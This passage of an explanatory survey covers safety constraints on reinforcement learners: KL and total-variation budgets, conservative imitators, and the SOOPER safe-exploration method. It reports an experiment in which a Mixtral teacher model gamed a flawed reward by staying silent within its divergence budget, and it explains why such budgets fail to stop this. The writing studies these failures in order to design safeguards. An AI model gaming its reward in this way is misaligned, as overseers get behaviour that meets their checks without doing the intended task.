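However, the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats fails in this way. That budget is about 14 bits, while Δ has to cover a description of the reward, the event and a search procedure, which could easily take hundreds of bits. The theorem is more relevant to a penalty per word or token, because a long-lived agent that diverges by 0.01 nats per token accumulates 1,000 nats in 100,000 tokens.

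Limiting the total variation distance would be worse, even with a perfect imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that a learner maximising reward under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions. If a flaw in the reward makes those actions harmful, the learner shifts as much probability to them as the limit allows.

In the accompanying 2024 experiment, one copy of the language model Mixtral played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget on moving towards silence and partly succeeded. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and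 to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was further from real human conversation than its limit allowed it to be from the imitator. Most of the divergence from the imitator came at the start, because silence is easy to predict once it has begun. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit, so a low divergence per token gives little reassurance. The experiment used few training runs and models that are now old, the behaviour was rude rather than dangerous, and the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple wasn't tested.

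The proposed remedy is to replace the imitator with the conservative one from 2022. As long as the expert's true policy is among the kept candidates, the conservative imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert does. Every learner within b nats of this imitator is then also within b nats of the expert, and anything the expert would never do is again impossible for the learner. A quantilizer that uses this imitator as its base would also regain its bound of p/q, since the base could err only by giving actions too little probability.

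The probabilities of a conservative imitator add up to less than one, however, so the learner must sometimes ask for help. When the 2024 paper appeared, nobody had a practical way to compute such an imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. Even with an exact conservative imitator, a budget of 10 nats would let the learner make a one-in-22,000 event certain, so the budget must also be small.

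### Handing control to a safe policy

The conservative imitator gives up control when it can't tell what the expert would do. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), bases the switch on predicted cost instead. It starts with a cautious policy that is known to be safe, which might come from a simulator, old data or demonstrations. The learner explores with its own policy. Before each action, it adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the safety limit, the cautious policy acts instead.

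Suppose the limit is 10, a run has cost 6 so far, and there is no discounting. The learner may overtake if the forecast for overtaking is 3, which brings the total to 9, but the cautious policy takes control if the forecast is 5, which brings it to 11. The forecast is pessimistic because SOOPER adds a penalty wherever its model of the environment is uncertain. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the learner needs the cautious policy less often.

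Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average safety cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. They also prove that performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof assumes well-behaved noise, a model whose error estimates are correct, a cautious policy that is safe, and known limits on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change.

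In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It also trained a small real race car with three tyres as obstacles, and over five training runs it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward without breaking the limit. In both settings, SOOPER estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which is not guaranteed to satisfy the assumption about error estimates.

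SOOPER must observe the safety cost as it acts, so it can't protect against harms that nobody measures. Its guarantee also applies only to an average, and the theory discounts later costs. Suppose the safety cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as 0.37, so the true collision rate can exceed the limit. Setting the limit to the expert's discounted collision rate would allow a comparison with the expert, but someone would have to measure that rate. SOOPER also relies on restarts between episodes, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning from a single run without restarts as an open problem.
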